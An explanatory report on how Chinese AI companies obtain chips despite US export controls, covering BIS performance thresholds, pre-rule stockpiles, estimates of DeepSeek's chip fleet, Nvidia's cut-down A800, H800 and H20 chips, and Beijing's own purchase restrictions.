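# How Chinese AI firms obtain computing power under US export controls

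## What the export controls limit and how Chinese firms can still get chips

US export controls require sellers to get the American government's permission before shipping the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, introduced these rules in October 2022 and has revised them repeatedly, most recently in November 2026. Despite the controls, Chinese firms have kept building large AI models. They use a mix of chips bought from Nvidia, the American market leader, before a rule took effect, weaker chips that Nvidia designed for China, chips from Huawei and other Chinese makers, data centres in other countries, and smuggled hardware.

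In its first rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the controls by arguing that China was using advanced chips to design weapons, speed up military planning and monitor its own citizens. The rule also covers civilian buyers because narrower bans had failed. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes one such failure. In 2015 the US government stopped Intel from selling its best server chips to a Chinese military university, but the university bought them through shell companies and went on building supercomputers.

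The 2022 rule requires an export licence, which is BIS's permission for a named seller to ship a controlled item to a named buyer. BIS announced that it would review most applications with a presumption of denial, which in practice made the requirement a ban.

### What an accelerator does

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to multiply large grids of numbers and add up the results. An AI model consists mostly of such grids, which hold billions of numbers called weights. Running the model means multiplying an input by these weights, layer after layer. An accelerator does thousands of these calculations in parallel, while an ordinary processor does only a few at a time. Before the controls, Nvidia had about 95% of AI chip sales in China, according to a Fubon Securities estimate cited by CSIS. Its share was so high partly because programmers had written so much of their software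 for CUDA, the layer through which programs use Nvidia chips.

Training is the computation that produces or improves a model. The computer runs text through the model, measures how far the output is from the target, adjusts every weight slightly, and repeats the process. Training a large model takes thousands of accelerators running for weeks or months. Inference, or serving, means running the finished model to answer users. Each answer takes far less computation than training, but the work continues for as long as the model is in use and grows with the number of users.

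A chip needs fast memory as well as fast arithmetic to do either job well. The weights are stored in memory beside the processor, which has to wait for them to arrive. A model with 70 billion weights at one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes. A chatbot writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip reads all the weights for every token. The memory of Nvidia's H100, the leading accelerator of 2023, delivers 3.35 terabytes a second, so one reading takes about 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic for that token, at roughly two operations per weight, takes about 0.14 milliseconds. With a single user, the processor would be idle more than 99% of the time. Operators use that idle time by computing answers for many users during each reading, but memory speed still limits how quickly each user gets a reply.

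High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked beside the processor, is important because it delivers data much faster than conventional memory. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* compares conventional memory to a warehouse across town from the factory, and HBM to a tower of eight to twelve storeys directly above the factory floor, with thousands of lifts. It puts conventional memory's delivery rate at 25 gigabytes a second and HBM's at 3.35 terabytes, more than 130 times as fast. Three companies make nearly all HBM. In 2023 SK Hynix of South Korea had 53% of the market, Samsung 38% and Micron of the United States 9%. HBM is also expensive. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* cites an estimate by Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that it accounts for roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip.

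Fast links between chips matter most in training. Each accelerator in a cluster processes its own share of the data and computes corrections to the model's weights. The chips must combine these corrections before starting the next step. If a model is too big for one chip's memory, engineers also split it across several chips, which pass intermediate results back and forth. When the links are slow, adding more chips increases the time they spend waiting for each other.

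### How the law measures a chip

BIS measures arithmetic speed as total processing performance (TPP). The formula, as it stands in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the maximum number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that a chip can theoretically perform in a second. Chip makers count each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed on the data sheet. The bit length is the size, in bits, of the numbers being multiplied. Multiplying the speed by the bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale, so 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers both score 4,800. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its highest score counts. The score excludes the higher speeds that makers advertise for "sparse"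 data, in which the chip can skip many zeros.

With Nvidia's rated speeds for 16-bit arithmetic, the sums for three of its chips are:

- A100: 312 × 16 = 4,992
- H100: 989 × 16 = 15,824
- H20: 148 × 16 = 2,368

The formula includes neither memory speed nor link speed. In October 2022 BIS tested link speed separately. A chip needed a licence only if it scored 4,800 or more and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. (The 2022 text did not use the name TPP, but its measure was nearly the same.) The link test was meant to restrict chips that customers wire together in data centres, while sparing those for games consoles and single computers. The A100 exceeds the 4,800 threshold by 4% and meets the 600-gigabyte threshold exactly, which suggests that BIS chose the thresholds to cover it.

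The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so a maker could avoid it by designing a chip that failed one. Nvidia cut the A100's link speed to 400 gigabytes a second, kept its computing speed the same, and sold the result in China as the A800. According to CSIS, BIS relied too much on link speed, which a manufacturer can easily lower, and underestimated how much computing power a buyer could get from many weaker chips.

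The October 2023 rule dropped the link test and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. Only silicon made with non-planar transistors, a modern type, counts toward the area. BIS wanted to stop customers from replacing one restricted chip with several small ones that together did the same work. If Nvidia cut the H100 design into quarters, each quarter would have a TPP of 3,956, below the 4,800 threshold. But its density would still be about 19, because TPP and area would shrink by the same factor.

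For data-centre chips the 2023 thresholds work as follows:

- A chip needs a licence if its TPP is 4,800 or more, or if its TPP is 1,600 or more and its density at least 5.92.
- A seller must notify BIS in advance, and wait up to 25 days for an objection, if the TPP is from 2,400 up to 4,800 and the density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or if the TPP is 1,600 or more and the density from 3.2 up to 5.92.
- Below those lines the chip thresholds require neither step.

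Chips that their makers neither design nor market for data centres fall outside these thresholds unless they reach a TPP of 4,800.

The H20, which Nvidia designed after this rule, has a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold. To keep its density below 3.2 TPP per square millimetre, a chip with that TPP needs more than 740 square millimetres of silicon. The H20 is a cut-down H100 with about 814 square millimetres, and this large area keeps its density to 2.9, within the legal limit.

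| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (TB/s) | October 2022 thresholds | October 2023 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | licence | licence |
| A800 (80 GB) | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 | no licence | licence |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 3.35 | licence | licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | no licence | no licence |

The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's total processing performance (TPP), but it reads its memory faster. This is a poor tradeoff for training, but TPP badly understates how useful the H20 is for serving models, because a chip spends much of its time during serving waiting for weights to arrive from memory.

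### From chips to memory, ownership and location

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted China's access to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024 through its rule *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Until then, Chinese companies could buy HBM in bulk even though they could not buy the finished accelerators that contained it. According to CSIS, the main target was Huawei, which was getting most of the HBM for its Ascend accelerators from Samsung. BIS could restrict sales by Samsung, a South Korean company, because the foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with American technology or machinery.

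The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also restricts exports by buyer. Its Entity List names organisations to which nobody may send controlled items without a licence. In September 2025 BIS extended these restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations, but six weeks later it suspended the extension for a year (Federal Register, 2025). BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published in the last days of the Biden administration, set out a far broader plan to license advanced chips worldwide, but the Trump administration never enforced it.

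In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips, subject to a list of conditions. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 and has faster memory, and its TPP is more than three times the 2022 limit. This time the agency capped both TPP, at 21,000, and memory speed, at 6,500 gigabytes a second.

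The newest rule covers remote use of chips. Export controls had applied to shipments, and nothing is shipped when a firm logs in to a computer in another country. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that Chinese companies were using data centres abroad and asked the public what to do about cloud providers, but it didn't act until three years later. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule is meant to bring remote use closer to the existing limits on physical shipment ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes the long-term trend since 2022 as clear, though the controls expanded "in fits and starts".

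| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| September 2022 | Nvidia and AMD, its American rival, disclose Commerce Department letters restricting sales of their best AI chips to China |
| 7 October 2022 | BIS issues the first general rule; its chip thresholds apply from 21 October |
| 25 October 2023 | BIS publishes the TPP and density thresholds, effective 17 November |
| 2 December 2024 | BIS restricts HBM and adds 140 organisations to the Entity List |
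| 15 January 2025 | BIS publishes the worldwide licensing plan, known as the AI Diffusion Rule |
| April 2025 | The US government requires a licence for the H20; in July it agrees to grant licences |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| 30 September 2025 | BIS extends Entity List restrictions to affiliates |
| 10 November 2025 | BIS suspends the affiliates rule until 9 November 2026 |
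| 15 January 2026 | BIS opens case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips |
| 19 November 2026 | BIS requires licences for chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese firms, and rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule |

### Who buys, and what each source depends on

Two groups of Chinese firms compete for the chips that remain available. One group is the cloud companies Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance (which created TikTok), Baidu and Huawei. They own large data centres, where they train their own models and rent out capacity. They can order tens of thousands of chips at a time and pay for them with revenue from advertising, shopping, games or telephone equipment.

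Independent model developers, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), MiniMax and StepFun, don't have a large cloud business behind them. Unusually, DeepSeek started with a stock of Nvidia chips from its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer. The others mostly rent computing power, often from a cloud company that has a rival model. An export rule can therefore hurt an independent developer that has never imported a chip, because its supplier has less computing power to rent out.

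Both groups draw on the same sources, directly or through a landlord:

- Nvidia chips bought before the rules took effect need nobody's further permission, but the stock can only age and shrink.
- Chips designed to stay under the limits, such as the H20, depend on a US decision, since Washington can move the limit or demand a licence, as it did in April 2025.
- The H200 depends on a US decision and a Chinese one, because BIS must license the export and Beijing must let the chips in.
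- Huawei's Ascend chips depend on factory output, both of the processors and of the HBM that goes with them.
- Chips from smaller Chinese makers and the cloud companies' own designs depend on factory output as well, and compete with Huawei for much of the same capacity.
- Computing power rented abroad depends on a foreign landlord and, since November 2026, on a US decision whenever the amount is large enough to need a licence.
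- Chips obtained without a licence depend on resellers willing to break the law, and so on how well the US government and the countries along the route enforce it.

Chinese chip designers cannot avoid the export controls by ordering from Taiwan or South Korea. The foreign direct product rule bars any manufacturer that uses American design software or equipment from making advanced AI chips for them without a licence. The Center for Strategic and International Studies noted that every advanced plant in the world relied on such technology in 2022. The remaining option is to use factories in China, where essentially only one company, the Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), could make these chips in December 2024. The US Bureau of Industry and Security restricts the machines that SMIC can buy.

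Beijing can hold back Chinese firms that want as many fast chips as possible. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo on the events of January 2026 from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, noted that Chinese authorities could approve H200 imports selectively or require a firm to buy domestic chips as a condition of approval. The memo called renting chips over the cloud "a path of least resistance" because the user needed neither an export licence nor an import approval. The rule of November 2026 is an attempt to close that path.

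## Nvidia chips bought before the rules took effect

Chinese firms can keep using the Nvidia chips they already own, whatever rules come later. A firm that expects a new rule therefore has good reason to buy and import more chips than it needs before the rule takes effect.

How many chips a firm can get before a rule takes effect depends on its cash and its place in Nvidia's queue. The firm has to pay now for chips that it may not fully use for a year or two, and Nvidia allocates its output well ahead. In August 2023, after reports of a Chinese buying rush, Nvidia told the Chinese outlet Yicai that internet and cloud companies often order many months in advance (Qian, 2023, *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says*). A firm that waits until Washington announces a rule is usually too late. Even an early order can fail, because the seller needs a licence if the rule is in force on the day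 the chips ship.

Nvidia also implied in its reply that some apparent stockpiling is ordinary purchasing by growing firms. China's best-known stock of Nvidia chips was not bought in response to export controls.

### High-Flyer's A100s

High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, used machine learning to trade shares. Its first large computer, Firefly I, had 1,100 Nvidia chips and cost about 200 million yuan. Its second, Firefly II, had about 10,000 A100s and cost 1 billion yuan, or roughly $150 million, according to Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), an interview with the founder, Liang Wenfeng. The University of Virginia's NSDPI (2025) dates the purchase to 2020, while *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, dates the construction to 2021. High-Flyer therefore bought the chips before the first controls of autumn 2022. Fortune (2025), citing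 the Financial Times, described the purchases as a side project that Liang's acquaintances saw as a quirky hobby.

The engineers saved money on the connections between chips. They bought the A100 as a plug-in card and put eight in each server, with one network card instead of the nine in Nvidia's A100 server. Each chip ran about 83% as fast as those in Nvidia's server, but the cluster cost half as much and used 40% less energy. This was a sensible trade in 2021, when many popular models had fewer than a billion weights and fitted easily on one card. Large language models are too big for one card, so the engineers later had to add direct bridges between pairs of cards.

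The cards therefore suited the models of 2021 better than later ones. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights. Storing them alone, at one byte each, would fill 17 of High-Flyer's 40-gigabyte cards. DeepSeek also did much of V3's training in 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, which the A100's circuits do not support. The company started with A100s but trained V3 on newer chips. By 2024 Liang was telling the Chinese outlet 36Kr that the company's problem was the controls on advanced chips and had never been money, according to UTS's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI*.

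### The orders of 2023

The big internet companies bought most heavily after the first rule, when Nvidia was selling them the A800 and the H800, a version of the H100 with similarly slowed links. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. According to TRT World's account of that report, *Chinese tech giants order $5B Nvidia chips amid US bans* (2023), $1 billion was for about 100,000 A800s to be delivered that year, or about $10,000 a chip. The remaining $4 billion was for delivery in 2024.

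ByteDance alone had ordered about $1 billion of Nvidia chips in 2023, also around 100,000 units, according to a Chinese report cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance Has Gobbled Up $1 Billion of Nvidia GPUs for AI* (2023). That was as much as the whole Chinese market had ordered in 2022. The report said the chips were a mix of H800s and A100s, and that ByteDance had ordered the A100s before Washington told Nvidia in August 2022 to stop selling them. The two reports give the same sum for different buyers and different chips, but the purchases may overlap, so adding the sums could count some purchases twice.

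The October 2023 rule threatened chip orders that Nvidia had not yet delivered. BIS announced the rule on 17 October and gave sellers 30 days before it took effect. Nvidia had already delivered its 2023 orders and was trying to ship some of the 2024 ones before the deadline, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Nvidia wobbles on fear U.S. export rules could force it to cancel* (Lim, 2023). But on 24 October, Nvidia disclosed that the US government had brought the restrictions on its chips into force immediately, which removed more than three weeks in which it could have shipped A800s and H800s. Nvidia now faced having to cancel the 2024 orders from Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and others, which the Journal put at more than $5 billion.

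In November 2023, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the company had been the first to order H800s and had one of the largest inventories of AI chips in China, Bloomberg reported. Lau expected the stock to last for at least a couple more generations of Hunyuan, Tencent's AI model. Tencent would keep its best chips for training and look for Chinese chips for inference, DigiTimes reported. Lau was less confident about the business of renting out computing power, which the restrictions would eventually affect, according to The Jakarta Post (2023).

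In 2025 Lau again said that Tencent had enough high-end chips for "a few more generations" of training, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China's Tencent boasts of 'strong stockpile' of AI GPUs*. Chinese firms could still buy Nvidia's H20 for much of the previous two years, and rushed to do so in early 2025. So even if the stock had not shrunk in that time, as his statement implies when taken literally, it is weak evidence of how long the 2023 chips alone would have lasted. As an executive, Lau also had a reason to reassure shareholders.

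### How many Nvidia chips DeepSeek has

Outsiders have argued most about how many chips DeepSeek has, because its low published training cost made it seem that the company needed few. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that DeepSeek trained the model on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on that cluster, and cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. The report adds that this figure covers only the official training run, not earlier research and test runs.

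Estimates of DeepSeek's whole fleet are far higher. According to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis guessed that the company had more than 50,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H800 and H20, when it had publicly acknowledged only its 10,000 A100s. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said on television that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, but the reporter Eduardo Baptista noted that he gave no evidence. heise online's *DeepSeek* suggests that Wang may have confused the H100 with the whole Hopper generation.

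The most detailed public estimate came a week later from Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*. They believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, in addition to older A100s. They put the cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion. heise online's breakdown of the estimate lists the other 30,000 Hopper chips as H20s. Since an H20 is much slower than an H100, the table below also converts the chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total speed in 16-bit arithmetic.

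| Chip | Estimated number, January 2025 | Speed relative to an H100 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | 0.32 | 3,150 |
| H800 | 10,000 | 1.00 | 10,000 |
| H100 | 10,000 | 1.00 | 10,000 |
| H20 | 30,000 | 0.15 | 4,500 |
| Total | 60,000 | | 27,650 |

DeepSeek's figure is compatible with the outside estimate because it covers only the chips used in one training run, while SemiAnalysis estimated all the chips that DeepSeek and High-Flyer could use for research, training, serving customers and trading. If the estimate of 10,000 H800s is right, the V3 run used about a fifth of them for two months, or roughly 3% of the chip-hours that those H800s alone could supply in a year. The rest would have been available for the experiments that DeepSeek left out of its $5.6 million cost figure.

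Leaked 2026 minutes of an investor meeting are harder to reconcile with the estimate. Zhang reports in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* that, according to the minutes, DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of them delivered in the previous two months. Before those deliveries it would have had fewer than 10,000, about a third of the total in the table. Fan and Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the minutes, and that Bloomberg had not verified the posts that spread them. If the minutes are genuine, Liang may have left out chips that High-Flyer uses, or SemiAnalysis's estimate may be too high. Liang also had a reason to stress how little computing power the company had, because he was asking investors for money to buy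 more. DeepSeek's Nvidia fleet at the start of 2025 could plausibly have been anywhere from under 10,000 to nearly 28,000 H100-equivalents.

### How a fixed stock ages

A chip bought in 2021 does as many calculations a second in 2026 as it did when new. Its owner falls behind because competitors keep adding chips, and newer chips are faster. If the leading developers multiply their computing power by *g* each year, a stock that once equalled theirs shrinks after *t* years to this fraction of it:

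share = 1 / *g*^*t*

An and colleagues cite an estimate that AI's demand for computing power was growing tenfold a year. The table also shows two slower rates for comparison.

| Years after purchase | Leaders grow 2.5-fold a year | Leaders grow 4-fold a year | Leaders grow 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| 2 | 16% | 6.3% | 1% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 1.6% | 0.1% |

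If the computing power used to train leading models grows fourfold a year, a firm whose whole stock of chips can train a leading model in one month would need four months to match the leaders' newest model a year later. After two years it would need sixteen months, and the model would be out of date by the time it was finished. On these assumptions, Lau's "couple more generations" in 2023 was about as much as a large stock could provide.

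For each additional year that a firm wants to keep up without buying more chips, it has to start with four times as much computing power. Lasting one year takes four times what it needs today, two years takes sixteen times, and three years takes sixty-four times. Few companies can pay for that much, and Nvidia would probably not have enough delivery slots.

Better software slows the decline. Lau suggested in 2025 that Tencent might double the efficiency of its inference, which would be equivalent to doubling the number of chips used for it. At fourfold annual growth, one doubling makes up for six months. Training is also becoming more efficient. Patel and colleagues cite an estimate that each year developers need only a quarter as much computing power to reach a given level of ability. A firm with a fixed stock of chips can therefore train better models every year, as DeepSeek did. But its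 American rivals have more chips and can use many of the same methods, especially when DeepSeek publishes them.

### Whether stockpiles defeated the early controls

There is a fair case that Chinese firms stockpiled Nvidia chips before the export rules took effect. CSIS found evidence of significant stockpiling in China under the 2022 rules, and Tencent told its investors that the 2023 rule would not hurt its AI models in the near term. Patel and colleagues attributed DeepSeek's large cluster mainly to the lag in export controls.

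However, much of that lag came from how BIS drafted the first rule. High-Flyer's A100s were the only chips in the SemiAnalysis estimate that clearly predated the rule. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with it, so no one could have stockpiled that chip beforehand. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* (2023) describes the A800 as a top seller in China until October 2023. If BIS had left out the link-speed test in 2022, as it did a year later, Nvidia would have needed a licence for both chips, and Tencent could not have stockpiled H800s. V3 is therefore better evidence that BIS chose a bad threshold than that stockpiling was effective. The H100s in the estimate, if DeepSeek had them, suggest that enforcement failed, since the US restricted the H100 at the same time as the A100.

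Gregory Allen of CSIS told the US House science committee that there was some merit in the argument that DeepSeek's efficiency shows the controls failed to restrain China's AI sector, but he rejected the further argument that developers no longer need huge numbers of advanced chips. Estimates of DeepSeek's fleet support him on the second point, since even at the low end the company probably had several times as many chips as it used for V3.

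The stockpiles mostly postponed the shortage for the largest buyers. In November 2025, two years after warning about the cloud business, Lau told analysts that Tencent had enough chips for its own use but that scarcity was holding back cloud revenue, as Sun reported. Lau said Tencent puts its own needs ahead of renting out chips when they are short, so its stockpile helped the developers that rent from it less. By mid-2026, DeepSeek's original stock no longer met its needs, according to Huxiu's *DeepSeek首轮融资500亿元，梁文锋个人出资200亿元* (2026).

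## Chips designed to stay under the limits: the A800, H800 and H20

Nvidia has repeatedly redesigned its chips to sell them in China without a licence. Each time, it lowered whichever speed was restricted at the time and kept the rest of the chip as fast as it could. The A800 and H800 have slower links between chips, while the H20 has slower arithmetic. As a result, the H800 is good for training models, and the H20 is mainly good for running them once they are trained.

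| Chip | Based on | What Nvidia cut | What Nvidia kept or improved | When US restrictions caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | A100 | Link speed, from 600 to 400 GB/s | Arithmetic and memory speed | October 2023 |
| H800 | H100 | Link speed, from 900 to 400 GB/s, and 64-bit arithmetic | 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, memory speed | October 2023 |
| H20 | H100 | 16-bit arithmetic, from 989 to 148 trillion operations a second | Link speed; more and faster memory | April 2025 |

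### Slower links in the A800 and H800

AI servers usually hold eight accelerators, which exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection. The H800's NVLink runs at 400 gigabytes a second instead of the H100's 900, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers. The same exchange therefore takes 2.25 times as long between H800s. Nvidia also slowed the H800's arithmetic on 64-bit numbers, which scientists need for simulations. This made little difference to AI developers, who use much shorter numbers.

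How much the slower links matter depends on how engineers divide a model among chips. One common method, tensor parallelism, splits every layer across several chips, which must combine their partial results at each layer before continuing. DeepSeek avoided this method when it trained V3 and instead used pipeline parallelism, in which each group of chips holds a few whole layers and passes its results to the next group. V3's pipeline had 16 stages. The engineers also scheduled the work so that chips could process one batch of data while sending another, which kept much of the transfer time from delaying the training.

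DeepSeek gave each H800 server eight network cards, where High-Flyer's A100 servers had one. Its engineers also wrote their own code for moving data between servers, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes. Because of the slower links, the company spent extra engineering time and could not use a convenient method, but it still trained a leading model. The links were probably a bigger problem for teams with less skill at this kind of programming.

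In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test, which brought both the A800 and the H800 under the controls. Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, later criticised Nvidia in public. CSIS quotes her as saying that if the company redesigned a chip around a particular limit so that China could use it for AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day." The government did not restrict the next such chip, the H20, until April 2025.

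### Slower arithmetic in the H20

Nvidia responded quickly to the October 2023 rule. It already had samples of three new chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2, and was about to start mass production when SemiAnalysis published their specifications. The H20 became the most important of the three.

To make the H20, Nvidia switched off 41% of the H100's cores, the units that do the calculations, according to Architects' Tech Alliance's *Analysis of Nvidia’s China‑Specific Cut‑Down GPUs*. The remaining 59% would perform about 584 trillion 16-bit operations a second at the H100's speed, but the H20 performs only 148 trillion, so Nvidia must also have slowed those cores to about a quarter of their normal speed.

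The rule did not limit memory, so Nvidia gave the H20 more and faster memory than the H100, with 96 gigabytes compared to 80.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Inference has two phases, and the H20 is slow at the first and fast at the second. In the first phase, called prefill, the chip processes the user's prompt. The whole prompt is available at the start, so the chip can work on thousands of tokens each time it reads the model's weights from memory, and its arithmetic speed determines how long the phase takes.

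In the second phase, called decode, the model writes its answer. Each token depends on the one before it, so the chip cannot process them together and has to reread the weights for each one. With few users, memory speed limits how fast the model can write.

Suppose a model has 40 billion weights (also called parameters), each stored as an 8-bit number, or one byte. The weights take up 40 gigabytes and fit on either chip. Processing one token takes about two operations per weight, or 80 billion operations. In 8-bit arithmetic the H20 can perform 296 trillion operations a second and the H100 about 1,979 trillion. Ignoring all other delays, the times are:

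- Prompt of 10,000 tokens: 800 trillion operations, which take 800 ÷ 296 = 2.7 seconds on the H20 and 800 ÷ 1,979 = 0.4 seconds on the H100.
- Each token of the answer: 40 gigabytes of reading, which takes 10 milliseconds on the H20, at 4,000 gigabytes a second, and 12 milliseconds on the H100, at 3,350.

The faster chip for a given request therefore depends on the lengths of the prompt and the answer. This table assumes an answer of 500 tokens, or a few paragraphs:

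| | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000-token prompt and answer | 5.3 s | 6.0 s |
| 10,000-token prompt and answer | 7.7 s | 6.4 s |

The H20 and the H100 break even when the prompt is about eight times as long as the answer. The H20 is better suited to a chatbot that answers short questions at length, and the H100 to a program that reads long documents and returns a sentence.

These calculations are for one user at a time. Operators usually serve many users with each reading of the weights, which favours the H100. In the 10 milliseconds the H20 takes to read the weights, it can do the arithmetic for about 37 tokens, one per user. The H100 can do it for about 295 in its 12 milliseconds. On these assumptions, the H100 generates text faster once a chip serves more than about 44 users at a time.

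Long conversations shift the balance back towards the H20. A chip stores intermediate results for each user's conversation and reads them again for every new token. After loading the 40-gigabyte model, an H20 has 56 gigabytes left for these results and an H100 has 40.

Published comparisons broadly agree with this arithmetic. SemiAnalysis found that one of the new China chips was over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20*, an essay arguing against the sales, reports that the H20 produces 20% more tokens a second than the H100 at its peak, with 25% less delay between tokens, but only when the chip serves few users at once. People who call the H20 better than the H100 for inference often leave out that condition.

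Operators can also run the two phases on different machines. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), DeepSeek does this with its H800s, using groups of 32 chips to read prompts and groups of 144 to write answers. Each prompt-reading chip takes in 9,213 tokens a second but computes only about 4,026 of them, because DeepSeek has saved results for the rest from earlier requests. A firm that does this could use H20s to write answers and keep its faster chips for reading prompts.

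Training is more like reading a prompt, because the text already exists and the chip processes thousands of tokens at once. Matching the arithmetic speed of the 2,048 H800s that trained V3 would take about 13,700 H20s, along with the servers, cables and electricity to run them. A rich firm could do that, but it would be wasteful. Reinforcement learning suits the H20 better than other training does, because much of the computation is writing. The model writes many answers to each problem, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the good ones.

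### The H20's rise and fall

Demand for the H20 jumped in early 2025 because Chinese cloud companies could offer their customers DeepSeek's popular free models. ECIPE, a think tank in Brussels, called the chip a "perfect match" for DeepSeek's approach, because models that use low-precision numbers benefit more from large, fast memory than from arithmetic speed.

The Information, an American technology publication, reported that Chinese firms ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s in the first three months of 2025. TBPN Digest (2025), a summary of a technology talk show, reported new orders for more than 1.3 million chips in a single week in April. At roughly $12,000 a chip, 1.3 million H20s would cost about $16 billion, so the two reports may well describe the same orders, with the summary wrong about the timing.

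Nvidia could not fill most of these orders. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, urged BIS to block H20 shipments under its existing powers and to extend the rules to inference chips. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip with equally fast memory or interconnects. As a result, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and for parts it had promised to buy.

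The Trump administration reversed its decision in July as part of a truce in its trade war with China, according to Fortune (2025). In August it added the condition that Nvidia give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China, which Miller, Heim and Schneider (2025) described as an export fee. The fee comes to $1,800 on a $12,000 chip.

By then the Chinese government had turned against the chip. At the end of July China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors, meaning hidden ways for outsiders to control them. In late August Beijing discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's chips and promoted Chinese alternatives, according to *China tells its tech companies they can’t buy AI chips from Nvidia* (2025).

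H20 sales never recovered from the American ban, which lasted about three months. Washington then allowed Chinese firms to buy the chip again, but their own government obstructed purchases. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told analysts in November 2025 that the H20 had brought in about $50 million in the latest quarter and that large orders had not come.

### From the H20 to workstation cards

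Nvidia also made the RTX Pro 6000D for China, using Blackwell, a newer design than the H20's. Several companies had said they would order tens of thousands of the chips before China's internet regulator told them in September 2025 to stop testing them and cancel their orders, according to Bloomberg's *China Orders Firms to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chip, FT Says* (2025). Only days earlier, Beijing had accused Nvidia of breaking competition law, according to Gordon's *Nvidia shares drop, China tech surges* (2025). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, responded that the US and China "have larger agendas to work out", as quoted in Reuters' *China Blocks Nvidia AI Chip Purchases* (2025).

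The cancelled orders probably did Chinese firms little harm. They covered tens of thousands of chips, far fewer than the H20 orders of that spring. *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese firms showed little interest in the 6000D because they hoped Washington would allow something stronger. One candidate was the B30A, a more powerful Blackwell chip, but President Trump refused to let China have it, according to the Institute for Progress.

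When firms could not get the better chips, they turned to cards made for gaming computers and designers' workstations. Beijing tried to limit this too, and in May 2026 it added the RTX 5090D V2, a gaming card Nvidia made for China, to its list of banned imports, according to Trivium China's *Beijing reportedly bans imports of some gaming chips* (2026). Yet Chinese technology companies bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards in a year, according to an October Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year*. Chinese factories had doubled their output of AI chips in 2026 and still could not meet demand.

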